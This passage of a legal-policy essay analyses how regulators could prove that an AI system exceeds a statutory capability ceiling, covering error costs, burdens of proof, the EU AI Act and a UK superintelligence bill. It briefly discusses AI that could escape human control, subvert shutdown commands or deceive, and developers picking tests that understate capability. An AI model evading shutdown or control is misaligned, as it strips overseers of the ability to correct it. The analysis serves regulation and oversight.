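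In that case the regulator would be prohibiting a system that is probably lawful. Similarly, Elkan (2001) notes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different starting points. Suppose an AI would bring benefits worth *V* whether or not it is lawful, and harm worth *H* only if it exceeds the ceiling. Prohibiting a lawful system loses *V*. Allowing an unlawful one causes a net loss of *H* − *V*, because the public still gets the benefits. The threshold for prohibition is then *V*/*H*. With benefits of 10 and harm of 20, it is 50%. A regulator who forgot to subtract the benefits would get 10/(10 + 20), or 33%, and would prohibit too often.

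### What goes into each cost

A wrongful prohibition deprives the public of a useful product. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments and strengthening cyber defence. OpenAI sells AI and has a reason to stress these benefits, but a regulator would still have to give them some weight. The developer also loses its investment, and its staff may be punished. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the Sanders and Casar bill would allow prison sentences and 10-year bans from the AI industry.

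Mistakes of this kind also weaken trust in the law. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They say it is unclear how to quantify the harm of violating that principle.

A missed breach allows whatever harm the legislature wanted to prevent. It may also be impossible to undo. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and no authority can recall them. Official clearance may encourage other developers to build equally capable systems.

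C_FN depends on how far a system exceeds the ceiling, because a system slightly over it may be hardly more dangerous than one slightly under it. If every true success rate was equally likely beforehand, 24 passes out of 40 would give an 89% probability that the rate is above 50% but only an 8% probability that it is above 70%. If serious harm starts at around 70%, a regulator that multiplied the full harm of a catastrophe by 89% would greatly exaggerate the danger.

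### A different threshold for each remedy

Both costs depend on what a finding of breach leads to. The table uses invented costs to illustrate this. It assumes that the authorities consider the remedies from mildest to most severe, so C_FN is the extra harm from not applying a remedy to an unlawful system when the milder ones are already in force.

| Remedy | C_FP | C_FN | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
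| Pause of a few weeks | 2 | 98 | 2% |
| Permanent ban | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Destruction of the model | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Prison | 50 | 5 | 91% |

A 74% probability of breach would justify the first three remedies but not prison, while a 21% probability would justify only the pause. The pause has the lowest threshold because it does little harm if imposed by mistake and prevents most of the immediate danger. Prison has the highest because imposing it by mistake ruins an innocent person's life and, once the system is gone, it adds only deterrence.

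Destruction is hard to justify if a sealed copy would protect the public almost as well. The authorities could return a sealed copy if they discovered a mistake, but someone could also steal it. The Sanders and Casar bill includes options milder than destruction. Tom's Guide reports that the new department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or modified, and the bill's summary provides for removing capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands.

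The bill's general pause on advanced AI does not require measuring capability. According to The Standard, the pause in the House version applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations and lasts until the department has its staff and safety rules in place. Computing power is much easier to establish than capability, but this pause would stop many systems that are far below the ceiling.

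Recent voluntary pauses give some idea of how much a wrongful prohibition could harm a developer. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 and says this hurt it competitively, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. Both companies presumably thought they could bear the delay. If a regulator imposed a pause on only one of them, it would probably hurt that company more.

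### Irreversibility, options and precaution

If only one of the two errors is reversible, that is a reason to risk that one, even when the average outcomes look similar. Suppose an AI has an 8% chance of being unsafe, and would bring a benefit of 10 units if it is safe and a loss of 100 if it isn't.

1. Releasing it now is worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.08 × 100, or 1.2 units on average.
2. Banning it forever is worth nothing, so an immediate release looks better.
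3. Suppose that waiting a year would reveal whether it is safe, at the cost of a tenth of the benefits. Waiting is then worth 0.92 × 9, or about 8.3 units.

The difference between 8.3 and 1.2 is the value of keeping the option open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this effect in 1974 for decisions about developing natural areas. The argument depends on the wait producing new information, since otherwise a year's delay would only lose benefits. The same argument counts against destroying a model, which is also irreversible.

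Supporters of precaution go further, holding that when a loss would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability well, policy should guard against the worst outcome first. OpenAI's leaders now take a position close to this. Anews reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. They argue that even an AI designed to follow human intentions could escape control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. But OpenAI also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so it argues more for conditions on progress than for a permanent ceiling.

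### Replies to the case for precaution

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because they all carry some risk. Banning an AI that would speed up drug development puts patients at risk, so strict precaution would forbid both the ban and the release. Sunstein did accept a narrower principle for catastrophes that takes account of the cost of precautions. His objection defeats precaution that considers only one kind of danger, but not the expected-cost rule, provided that the regulator also counts the dangers of prohibition.

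A second problem is that a large enough possible loss dominates every decision. If a missed breach is a million times as bad as a wrongful prohibition, the regulator should prohibit any system with more than about a one in a million chance of being over the ceiling. In the example with 10% unlawful systems, that means prohibiting any system that passes more than five of the 40 tasks. A lawful system with a 40% pass rate would score low enough to be allowed in only about one in 7,000 tests. Even passing none of the tasks might not be enough, since the chance that the test itself is faulty is surely greater than one in a million. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero justifies prohibition, so testing is pointless. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that cost-benefit analysis with infinities tends to produce absurd conclusions. This is a good reason to put a finite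 value on the loss, but not to ignore a catastrophe whose probability is, say, 5%.

Competition between countries can change the threshold even more. Suppose a wrongful prohibition does 1 unit of harm (C_FP) and a missed breach does 99 (C_FN), which gives a threshold of 1%. If there is a 90% chance that a foreign developer will cause the same harm anyway, a domestic prohibition prevents only a tenth of the expected harm, and C_FN falls to 9.9. If prohibiting a system also sets the country back 5 units by letting rivals get ahead, that loss occurs whether or not the system is lawful. It therefore raises C_FP to 6 and lowers C_FN to 4.9, which brings the threshold to 55%.

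Critics of the Sanders and Casar bill argue that slowing AI development could weaken American competitiveness. This objection weakens as the potential harm from a breach grows, because getting ahead is no advantage if the result is a catastrophe for everyone. The bill's summary also commits the United States to seeking international agreements and export controls.

OpenAI proposes common standards so that cautious developers don't lose ground to rivals. These standards would need a measure that rivals can check. OpenAI suggests combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with other evaluations. But according to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures.

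People also disagree about whether exceeding the ceiling would be catastrophic. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI as a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects come mainly from how people deploy it and spread over decades. On this view, restricting powerful AI to a few companies makes things worse by concentrating the market and creating single points of failure. They also argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no proper basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

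Disagreement about how likely a breach is to cause a catastrophe can affect the decision more than the test result does. Suppose a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm and a wrongful prohibition would do 1. Someone who thinks a breach has a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe should set C_FN, the expected harm from a missed breach, at 100 and prohibit when the probability of a breach exceeds about 1%. Someone who puts that chance at 0.001% should set C_FN at 0.1 and prohibit only above about 91%. Testing the AI on more tasks would help both estimate its capability but would not bring their thresholds closer together.

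A legislature that enacts a ceiling has already taken a side in this dispute, so it should set the relative weight of a wrongful prohibition and a missed breach, or the threshold that follows from it, in the statute. Otherwise each official and judge would apply a personal view of AI risk, and identical scores would lead to different verdicts.

### Deterring harmful projects and chilling harmless ones

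The expected-cost rule takes the system under review as given, but developers decide what to build partly based on how the law will treat them. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, argues that this changes the problem whenever a legal finding is meant to punish past conduct.

The expected sanction for an act is the chance that the authorities examine it, times the chance that they then find the person liable, times the size of the penalty. Accepting weaker evidence raises the expected sanction for harmful acts, which deters some of them. It also raises the expected sanction for harmless acts that look similar, and so discourages, or "chills", some of those. Kaplow compares two quantities:

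deterrence benefit = harmful acts newly deterred × (harm of each − private benefit of each)

chilling cost = harmless acts newly chilled × private benefit of each

In Kaplow's figures, accepting slightly weaker evidence raises the expected sanction from 100 to 110 for a harmful act and from 10 to 12 for a harmless one. This newly deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the harmful act, or about 105 on average. If each harmful act does 300 in damage, society gains 195 for each one deterred. It loses about 11 for each harmless act deterred. If the change stops five developers from exceeding an AI ceiling, society gains 975, so the change is worth making as long as it discourages no more than 88 harmless projects.

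Neither formula includes the probability that a particular defendant is guilty. The best evidence threshold could be very low if the harmful acts are devastating and easy to deter and few harmless ones are at risk, or very high if the reverse is true. Demanding stronger evidence can even increase the number of wrongful findings, because people then undertake more of the harmless projects that courts confuse with harmful ones.

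For licences, drug approvals and other decisions about future conduct, by contrast, Kaplow's best threshold depends on how common harmful applications are, how strongly the evidence points to harm, and the harms and benefits of each outcome. The expected-cost rule uses the same factors, so it is the right starting point for approving an AI before release. For penalties that both deter and restrict future conduct, such as prison or the loss of a licence, Kaplow adds up the benefits and costs of both effects.

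Kaplow admits that the quantities are hard to measure. For an AI ceiling, estimating them is close to guesswork, since only a few companies can build such systems and nobody has yet faced the penalties. Many people would also refuse to treat the punishment of an innocent person as just another harm to be weighed. Kaplow does recognise that a government may use weak proof requirements to attack its political opponents. That danger is a reason to demand stronger evidence in civil as well as criminal cases, including under a law that would let officials dissolve a company.

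### Developers who stop well short of the ceiling

Chilling mainly affects people whose conduct could be mistaken for a breach. In Kaplow's speeding example, these are the innocent drivers just under the limit. The decision rule determines how far below an AI ceiling the effect reaches. The table extends the earlier rates of wrongful prohibition on the 40-task test to systems further below the 50% ceiling.

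| True success rate | Regulator must prove breach (26 or more passes) | Face value (21 or more) | Developer must prove compliance (15 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0% | 43.7% | 96.0% |
| 40% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 68.3% |
| 30% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 19.3% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.8% |

A developer willing to accept a 1% risk of a wrongful finding could build a system with a true rate of up to about 45% under the first rule, but only about 20% under the last. For cautious companies, the last rule therefore lowers the effective ceiling from 50% to about 20%. They would stop even earlier than that, because they must choose the size of a training run before they know how capable the system will be.

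Whether this matters depends on the systems between 20% and 45%. If they include most of the useful products, deterring developers from building them does a lot of harm. If they offer little that weaker systems don't, a wide buffer does little harm and also guards against developers overshooting by accident. A legislature that wants the buffer could instead set a lower ceiling.

A more precise test reduces the chilling effect on developers without reducing protection. With 400 tasks, the same cautious developer could go up to about 40% even if it had to prove compliance.

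### When another round of testing is worth the delay

The regulator can run another 40 tasks before deciding whether to allow or prohibit the system. In the earlier example, the probability of a breach is 74% after the first round, and we assume that each error causes a loss of 1 unit.

1. If the regulator decides now, it should prohibit the system. The chance that this is a mistake is 26%, so the expected cost is 0.26.
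2. After a second round, it should prohibit the system if at least 19 of the 40 new tasks were passes. Fewer than half are enough because the first round already points to a breach.
3. A lawful system would reach 19 passes 21% of the time, and an unlawful one would fall short 4% of the time.
4. The expected cost after the second round is 0.26 × 0.21 + 0.74 × 0.04, or about 0.08.

The second round is therefore worth about 0.18 units, and the regulator should run it if the combined loss from testing and delay is smaller than that. The next table repeats the calculation for the other loss ratios, with the less harmful error always counted as a loss of 1 unit.

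| Relative costs | Best verdict now | Expected cost now | After 40 more tasks | Value of the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | prohibit | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| A missed breach costs 99 times as much | prohibit | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| A wrongful prohibition costs ten times as much | allow | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

Testing has little value in the middle row because it would rarely change the verdict. When a missed breach is that harmful, the regulator would allow the system only if it passed 13 or fewer of the new tasks, and even a lawful system would score that low only 21% of the time.

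The loss from delay depends on the verdict the regulator would otherwise reach. If it would prohibit the system anyway, a pause for more testing loses no benefits, so the only cost is the test itself. If it would allow the system, the pause holds back a product that may be lawful. Suppose the system would be useful for two years before something better replaced it, and a second round of testing takes a month. In the bottom row, a wrongful prohibition is a loss of 10 units, so delaying a lawful system by one month out of 24 loses about 0.42. The system has a 26% chance of being lawful, so the expected loss from the delay is about 0.11 units, well below the 0.48 the test is worth.

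A second round would not correct systematic errors, such as those from a faulty grader. Capability tests also cannot reduce uncertainty about how much harm a breach would do. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that governments should make gathering evidence on such harm an AI policy goal in its own right, and notes that strikingly little is known about how malicious people actually use AI.

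## Which side should have to prove its case

With a result such as 24 passes out of 40, the verdict can depend on which side has the burden of proof, so a law that sets a ceiling has to assign that burden.

### Producing evidence and persuading the court

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production (the "evidential burden" in English law) is the duty to present enough evidence for the court to take an issue seriously. The burden of persuasion (or "legal burden") is the duty to convince the court. A regulator with 24 passes has probably met the burden of production, because a reasonable judge could find a breach on that evidence, but it may still fail to persuade the judge.

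The burden of persuasion matters more when the standard of proof is higher. In the earlier example, where ten of every 100 systems are unlawful, 24 passes give a 74% probability of a breach. If the winner needs a probability above 50%, the regulator wins whichever side bears the burden. If the winner needs 90%, neither side can reach it with any result from 21 to 25 passes, so the side with the burden loses.

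In theory, under a more-likely-than-not standard, the burden of persuasion decides only exact ties. It matters more in practice because judges can rarely put a definite probability on a claim, and because gaps in the evidence usually hurt the side that had to fill them.

A presumption can shift either the burden of producing evidence or the burden of persuading the court. In American federal civil cases, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of production, under Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Suppose a statute presumes a breach whenever a system scores above 50%. The developer could respond with an expert who had found broken test items, and the regulator would then have to prove the breach from all the evidence. A stronger presumption would require the developer to persuade the court that the system was lawful. When a criminal statute requires the accused to persuade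 the court on some issue, usually a defence, lawyers call this a reverse burden.

### Why the government might have to prove a breach

Criminal law starts from the presumption of innocence. In *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), the House of Lords held that the prosecution must prove guilt, with exceptions for insanity and for defences where Parliament has provided otherwise. The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of every element of a crime. The Sanders and Casar bill allows prison terms of up to 20 years, and the British bill allows up to life, so the presumption is a very strong reason to make the government prove its case at a criminal trial. It is a much weaker reason when an official is deciding whether to approve a product, because refusing approval doesn't punish anyone.

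A second reason is that it is hard to prove a negative. This matters little for a ceiling on average success. But if the law forbids any success at all, almost every developer with the burden of proof would lose, because no test can show that an AI will never succeed.

Requiring officials to prove their case also limits their discretion. Small tests of systems near the ceiling are usually inconclusive, so an official who never has to prove anything could refuse approval to an unpopular company and defend the refusal by truthfully saying that the test was inconclusive.

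The US Supreme Court considered a similar danger in *Speiser v. Randall* (1958). California required people claiming a tax exemption to prove that they did not advocate overthrowing the government. The Court held that a person who has to prove the lawfulness of what he says "must steer far wider of the unlawful zone". AI developers have a weaker claim to protection than political speakers, but having to prove compliance would likewise make cautious developers stop well short of the ceiling.

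### Why the developer might have to prove compliance

The developer has the model, the training records and the earlier versions, and it can decide what outsiders see. British testers depend on developers' cooperation. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records a minister's answer that AISI evaluates models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and has tested more than 30. If a regulator had to prove a breach and the developer could withhold the evidence, the regulator would often lose.

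When the side with the burden of proof knows less than the other side, better access to information can solve the problem without moving the burden. In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), parents who challenged a school's plan for their disabled child argued that the school should bear the burden because it knew more. The US Supreme Court left the burden on the parents, partly because the law already gave them access to records and to an independent evaluation.

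Another argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it creates the risk and profits from it, while the people exposed to the risk had no say. Several industries already put the burden on the producer. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it in the United States, and the EU's chemicals law, REACH, has the principle "no data, no market".

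American chemicals law shows what can happen when the burden of proof is on the government. Under a 1976 statute, the Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which it issued in 1989. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. In 2016, Congress changed the law so that the agency must make a finding about a new chemical's risk before anyone can sell it.

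Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for the drug model in a debate with Dean Ball on the podcast *Doom Debates* in late 2025. He said AI companies should have to convince independent experts that a powerful system is safe enough before releasing it, so that critics would no longer have to prove it dangerous. Ball, a policy analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, replied that "superintelligence" is too poorly defined to regulate this way, and that requiring proof of safety before a general-purpose technology is released would block a great deal of useful AI.

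Ball's objection to advance proof is stronger against a general safety requirement than against a capability ceiling. A drug company tests its product for a stated use, whereas nobody can list every use of a general AI. But under a numerical ceiling, the developer has to prove only that the system's capability is below that number. Ball's objection about definitions applies to both. Vague definitions also make the choice of burden more important, because they leave more cases that neither side can prove, and the side with the burden loses those cases.

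A forum post, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, proposes strict liability (liability without proof of intent or carelessness) for developing specific dangerous capabilities, which the law would define in advance, much as nuclear agreements use quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium. This would avoid arguments over what a developer intended, but someone would still have to prove that the system had the capability, and a tendency to deceive is far harder to measure than a mass of plutonium. The post also says that American export law punishes unlicensed exports regardless of intent. That is true of civil penalties, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

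Developers who must prove that a system is below the ceiling may choose tests on which it does badly. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring them to run the same tests on a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. Suppose a testing method detects the capability in half of such models and never reports it by mistake. A negative result then halves the odds that the system has the capability, which lowers a 50% probability to 33%. If the method detected the capability in 95% of such models, a negative result would lower the probability from 50% to less than 5%.

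### Between the two extremes

A legislature can also require the government to produce the initial evidence and the developer to answer it. American drug regulators followed this procedure when they withdrew approval for poultry farmers to use Baytril, an antibiotic made by Bayer. Its use was breeding resistant bacteria that could infect people. The Food and Drug Administration's veterinary centre first had to produce evidence that raised serious questions about the drug's safety. Bayer then had to prove that the drug was safe, but it failed to do so, and the approval ended in 2005.

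For an AI ceiling, a score could serve as the initial evidence. Suppose at least 21 passes out of 40 create a presumption of breach, which the developer can rebut if the system passes no more than 20 of 40 new tasks. The table compares this rule with the earlier ones across 100 systems, 90 with a true success rate of 40% and 10 with a rate of 60%.

| Rule | Lawful systems prohibited | Unlawful systems allowed |
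|---|---|---|
| Face value | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Regulator must prove breach | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| Developer must prove compliance | 61.5 | under 0.1 |
| Presumption with one chance to rebut | 0.5 | 2.4 |

The presumption does well here partly because it uses more tasks, although only about 15 of the 100 developers would need the second test. It is harder on systems close to the ceiling, and one exactly at the ceiling would still have a 19% chance of failing both tests. The rule would also have to allow only one attempt at rebuttal, or developers could keep testing until they passed.

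Article 51 of the EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in a "systemic risk" category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that, exceptionally, its model poses no systemic risk. If it doesn't support its arguments well enough, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case itself, using criteria in an annex. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

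A presumption is useful only if the fact that triggers it is easier to prove than the fact it presumes. The number of computing operations used in training meets this test, because a developer can calculate it from its hardware and training time, usually before the model is finished. It is a poor guide to capability, since training methods improve and a newer model can outperform an older one that took more computing. The EU can tolerate this because a wrongly classified developer takes on duties such as testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents, but can still sell its model.

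AI companies have adopted a similar approach in their safety policies. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model had reached its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanied it, that it was applying stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls, and on 1 September it treated the model as having reached that level.

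These policies in effect make the company's own evaluators prove that a capability is absent. This works reasonably well when a mistake only means more safeguards. But if "cannot rule out" triggered a prohibition, almost any advanced model would be banned, because tests can seldom rule out a rare or hidden ability. A legal ceiling could also discourage companies from announcing that they can't rule out a capability. A prosecutor could use the admission to show that the company knew of the risk, so its lawyers would probably advise it to stop making such announcements.

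The burden can also change between approval and prosecution. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Sanders and Casar bill requires federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system, and an applicant for approval would usually have to prove its own case. If the government later prosecuted the applicant, it would still have to prove guilt. To keep that burden on the government, courts must not treat a refusal of approval as proof of a breach, since the refusal may mean only that the evidence was inconclusive.

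Independent testers can serve every stage. The regulator could choose them and the developer could pay, so that neither side controlled the method.

### The offences in the British bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill shows how presumptions and defences might work in a criminal statute. ControlAI, a campaign group, says in its *UK ASI Draft Bill* that it wrote the bill with support from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer. It published the text on 7 September 2026 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026), and Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, presented the bill the next day. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists it as a ten-minute rule motion, which lets an MP make a short speech for a new bill.

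The government refused to support the bill because a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister to back the bill. Its second reading, the first full debate, was scheduled for 13 November, and it was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

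The clause numbers below come from the draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Pinsent Masons and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote the definition of superintelligence from the bill that Sobel introduced. That definition matches the draft's except that "capabilities" has become "capability", so the two texts are probably close, but other clauses may differ.

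The definition covers an AI system that can seriously damage national security because of its capabilities to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It has no human benchmark. The draft's five main offences are based on this definition.

| Clause | Conduct | State of mind | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
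| 7(1)(a) | activities designed to develop superintelligence or help its development | intention | life in prison |
| 7(1)(b) | activities that risk doing so | reckless disregard | life in prison |
| 9 | deploying or operating superintelligence | intention | life in prison |
| 13(9) | breaking rules on precautions | none, but there must be no reasonable excuse | a fine |
| 14 | listed "accelerants", such as automated AI research | intention | life in prison |

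For the four offences that carry a life sentence, a company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. (The clause that sets the fine for breaking the rules on precautions refers to clause 13(7), which contains no offence. This looks like a drafting mistake.)

Only clause 9 clearly requires proof that a superintelligent system exists. Under clause 14, prosecutors would have to prove that someone intentionally pursued, for example, AI systems that carry out much of AI research with "material autonomy". They wouldn't have to measure capability. The draft thus avoids much of the measurement problem by prohibiting steps towards superintelligence.

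Clause 7(2) extends the ban on helping development to any activity designed to produce a "material improvement" in an AI's ability to do any of the following without meaningful human direction: carry out cyberattacks, manipulate people, acquire financial resources or develop high-risk technology. A company that deliberately trained a model to break into computers more effectively could therefore commit an offence even if the model was far from superintelligent. Clause 7(3) rules out a defence that the work was meant to be beneficial.

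### From a better score to a finding of recklessness

The draft's presumptions mostly concern recklessness. Recklessness under clause 8(1) requires a substantial risk that the person's activities could lead to superintelligence. The person must also have failed to consider that risk properly, or gone ahead despite it, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. English criminal law has usually required awareness of the risk since *R v G* (2003). The draft does not, because a person who never noticed the risk can still have failed to consider it properly.

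Clause 8(2) presumes the substantial risk if the activities led to a material improvement in a listed skill, or were materially connected with one. Improvement in one skill is weak evidence that a system is close to superintelligence, since ordinary new models are often better at cyberattacks than earlier ones. But the clause presumes only a risk. If a 1% chance of the state losing control to an AI counts as substantial, presuming that risk is much easier to defend than presuming that the system is superintelligent.

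The trigger is still hard to establish, unlike the EU's count of computing operations. Under clause 13(2), an improvement is material if "a person with relevant expertise" would consider it a meaningful increase on the evidence reasonably available at the time. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network attack. The older one finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the newer one in 6 of 10, which the earlier calculation translated into about a 90% probability that the newer one was better. Many experts would call that a meaningful increase.

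A prosecutor would then have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that an expert would take this view, which is easier than proving beyond reasonable doubt that the model improved. The jury could be certain of the expert's opinion while a 10% doubt remained about the capability. The clause also has no rule for when qualified experts disagree, so trials could become the "battles of experts" that Alito complained of in the IQ cases.

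The clause also does not fix the starting point for measuring an improvement. It refers to an increase in "the AI system's capacity". A model trained from scratch starts with no capacity, so on a literal reading almost every advanced model would show a material improvement. Far fewer would do so if each were compared with the developer's previous model, or with the best model already available. Parliament would have to choose one of these comparisons for the presumption to single out dangerous projects.

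Clause 13(3) lets ministers set test methods and thresholds but makes the results "evidence (but not conclusive evidence)" of a material improvement. A score over the threshold wouldn't be enough to convict if the court doubted the test, and a score under it wouldn't guarantee an acquittal. This makes it harder for developers to design a model around one known test. It also leaves honest developers without a score they know will protect them from conviction, which pushes them to stay further from the legal limit.

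The draft gives the government one duty to justify its rules. Before making rules on precautions, ministers must explain to Parliament, with evidence or reasoning, why the precautions are adequate and restrict no more than the threats require. They must then review this explanation at least every six months.

Breaking those rules can bring a fine, and under clause 8(3) it also establishes recklessness "in the absence of evidence to the contrary" if the breach happened at the time of the alleged offence and was materially connected with the risk. The accused can answer this with evidence, for instance that the company used a stricter filter on its training data than the one in the rules. The court must also consider any extra precautions, how foreseeable the risk was and any failure to act on warnings or test results.

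Clause 8(2) has no such wording about contrary evidence, so a court could read its presumption of substantial risk as conclusive. Prosecutors would then be able to establish recklessness mainly by proving a better score and a rule violation, for a crime with a possible life sentence.

### Reverse burdens and a life sentence

The clearest reverse burden in the draft applies to individuals. Clause 22(1) treats anyone partly responsible for another person's offence, or who took part in the activities behind it, as having committed it too. An engineer could therefore be guilty of a company's offence without any proof of what the engineer knew. Clause 22(2) provides a defence, but the individual has to "show" all three of the following:

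- They had no intention of taking part in activities that might amount to an offence.
- They could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.
- They took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

If "show" means "persuade the jury", an engineer whose account the jury thought 45% likely to be true would be convicted and could go to prison for life. If it means only "produce evidence", the prosecution would have to disprove the account beyond reasonable doubt.

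British courts have dealt with this question for other crimes. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that criminal law may use presumptions if they stay within reasonable limits, take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The House of Lords then applied this principle to particular offences.

| Case | Offence | Maximum sentence | What the accused had to establish | Burden allowed |
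|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R v Lambert* (2001) | possessing class A drugs with intent to supply | life | that he neither knew nor suspected that he had drugs | evidence only |
| *R v Johnstone* (2003) | selling goods with a false trade mark | 10 years | a reasonable belief that the mark was lawful | persuasion |
| *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004) | being in charge of a car while over the alcohol limit | 3 months | that he was not likely to drive | persuasion |
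| *Attorney General's Reference No 4 of 2002* (2004) | belonging to a banned organisation | 10 years | that he had not taken part in it since the ban | evidence only |

A long maximum sentence counts against a reverse burden but doesn't rule it out. Trade mark offences and membership of a banned organisation had the same maximum, yet the judges treated them differently. They also considered how blameworthy the conduct would be without the defence and how easily the accused could prove it. A trader chose to enter a business with known risks and can explain where his goods came from, whereas a former member of a secret organisation may have no way of proving that he stopped taking part.

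*Lambert* is the closest match for clause 22(2), because it combined a possible life sentence with a defence about the accused's own knowledge. A junior engineer may see only a small part of a training project and have no access to the company's records after leaving. A court would probably interpret "show" as a duty to produce evidence. The argument for a full reverse burden is stronger for a chief executive, who chose the project and can document the precautions, and for the requirement to take reasonable steps. In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal let health and safety law put that burden on an employer, partly because the offence wasn't punishable by imprisonment.

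Clause 8(3) would probably survive a challenge, since it already requires only evidence. Clause 8(2) would be safer with the same wording. The Human Rights Act requires British courts to read an Act of Parliament compatibly with the right to a fair trial as far as possible, though they can't strike it down. Parliament could remove the doubt by using the formula in section 118 of the Terrorism Act 2000. Under that formula, once the accused has produced enough evidence to raise the issue, the court assumes that the defence is satisfied unless the prosecution disproves it beyond reasonable doubt.

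### Getting the evidence out of the developer

The draft's inspection powers reduce the need for reverse burdens. Under clause 25, inspectors can demand access to an AI system, run their own tests on it and require technical help. They can also stop the developer from watching the tests or keeping details of them, which protects secret test items from contamination. But if prosecutors used the results at trial, the accused would need to examine the test to challenge it. A court could let a defence expert inspect the items on condition of secrecy.

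Inspectors can also demand explanations, and clause 37 allows prosecutors to use information from inspections. This could conflict with *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that prosecutors had violated the right to a fair trial by using answers that a businessman had to give to government inspectors. The court distinguished such answers from material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents and blood samples. Model weights and training logs seem to be material of this kind, so prosecutors could probably use them even if they couldn't use an engineer's compelled explanation.

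The penalties for hiding evidence are much lower than those for the main offences, so a guilty developer would have a reason to destroy it. Deleting a model in breach of a preservation notice carries at most two years in prison, even if the model could have helped to prove an offence with a life sentence. Raising the two-year maximum would help. Courts in civil proceedings could also presume that a model exceeded the ceiling if the company deliberately destroyed it after receiving such a notice, unless the company proved otherwise.

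## How strong the proof should be

The standard of proof can depend on the legal power being used, since an official needs less justification to inspect a laboratory than a prosecutor needs to imprison its director.

### The standards and their numbers

American law uses a series of increasingly strict standards. Reasonable suspicion lets a police officer stop someone briefly, and probable cause allows an arrest or a search. Civil cases ordinarily require a preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim is more likely true than not. Courts require clear and convincing evidence for some fraud claims and for ending someone's rights as a parent. Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

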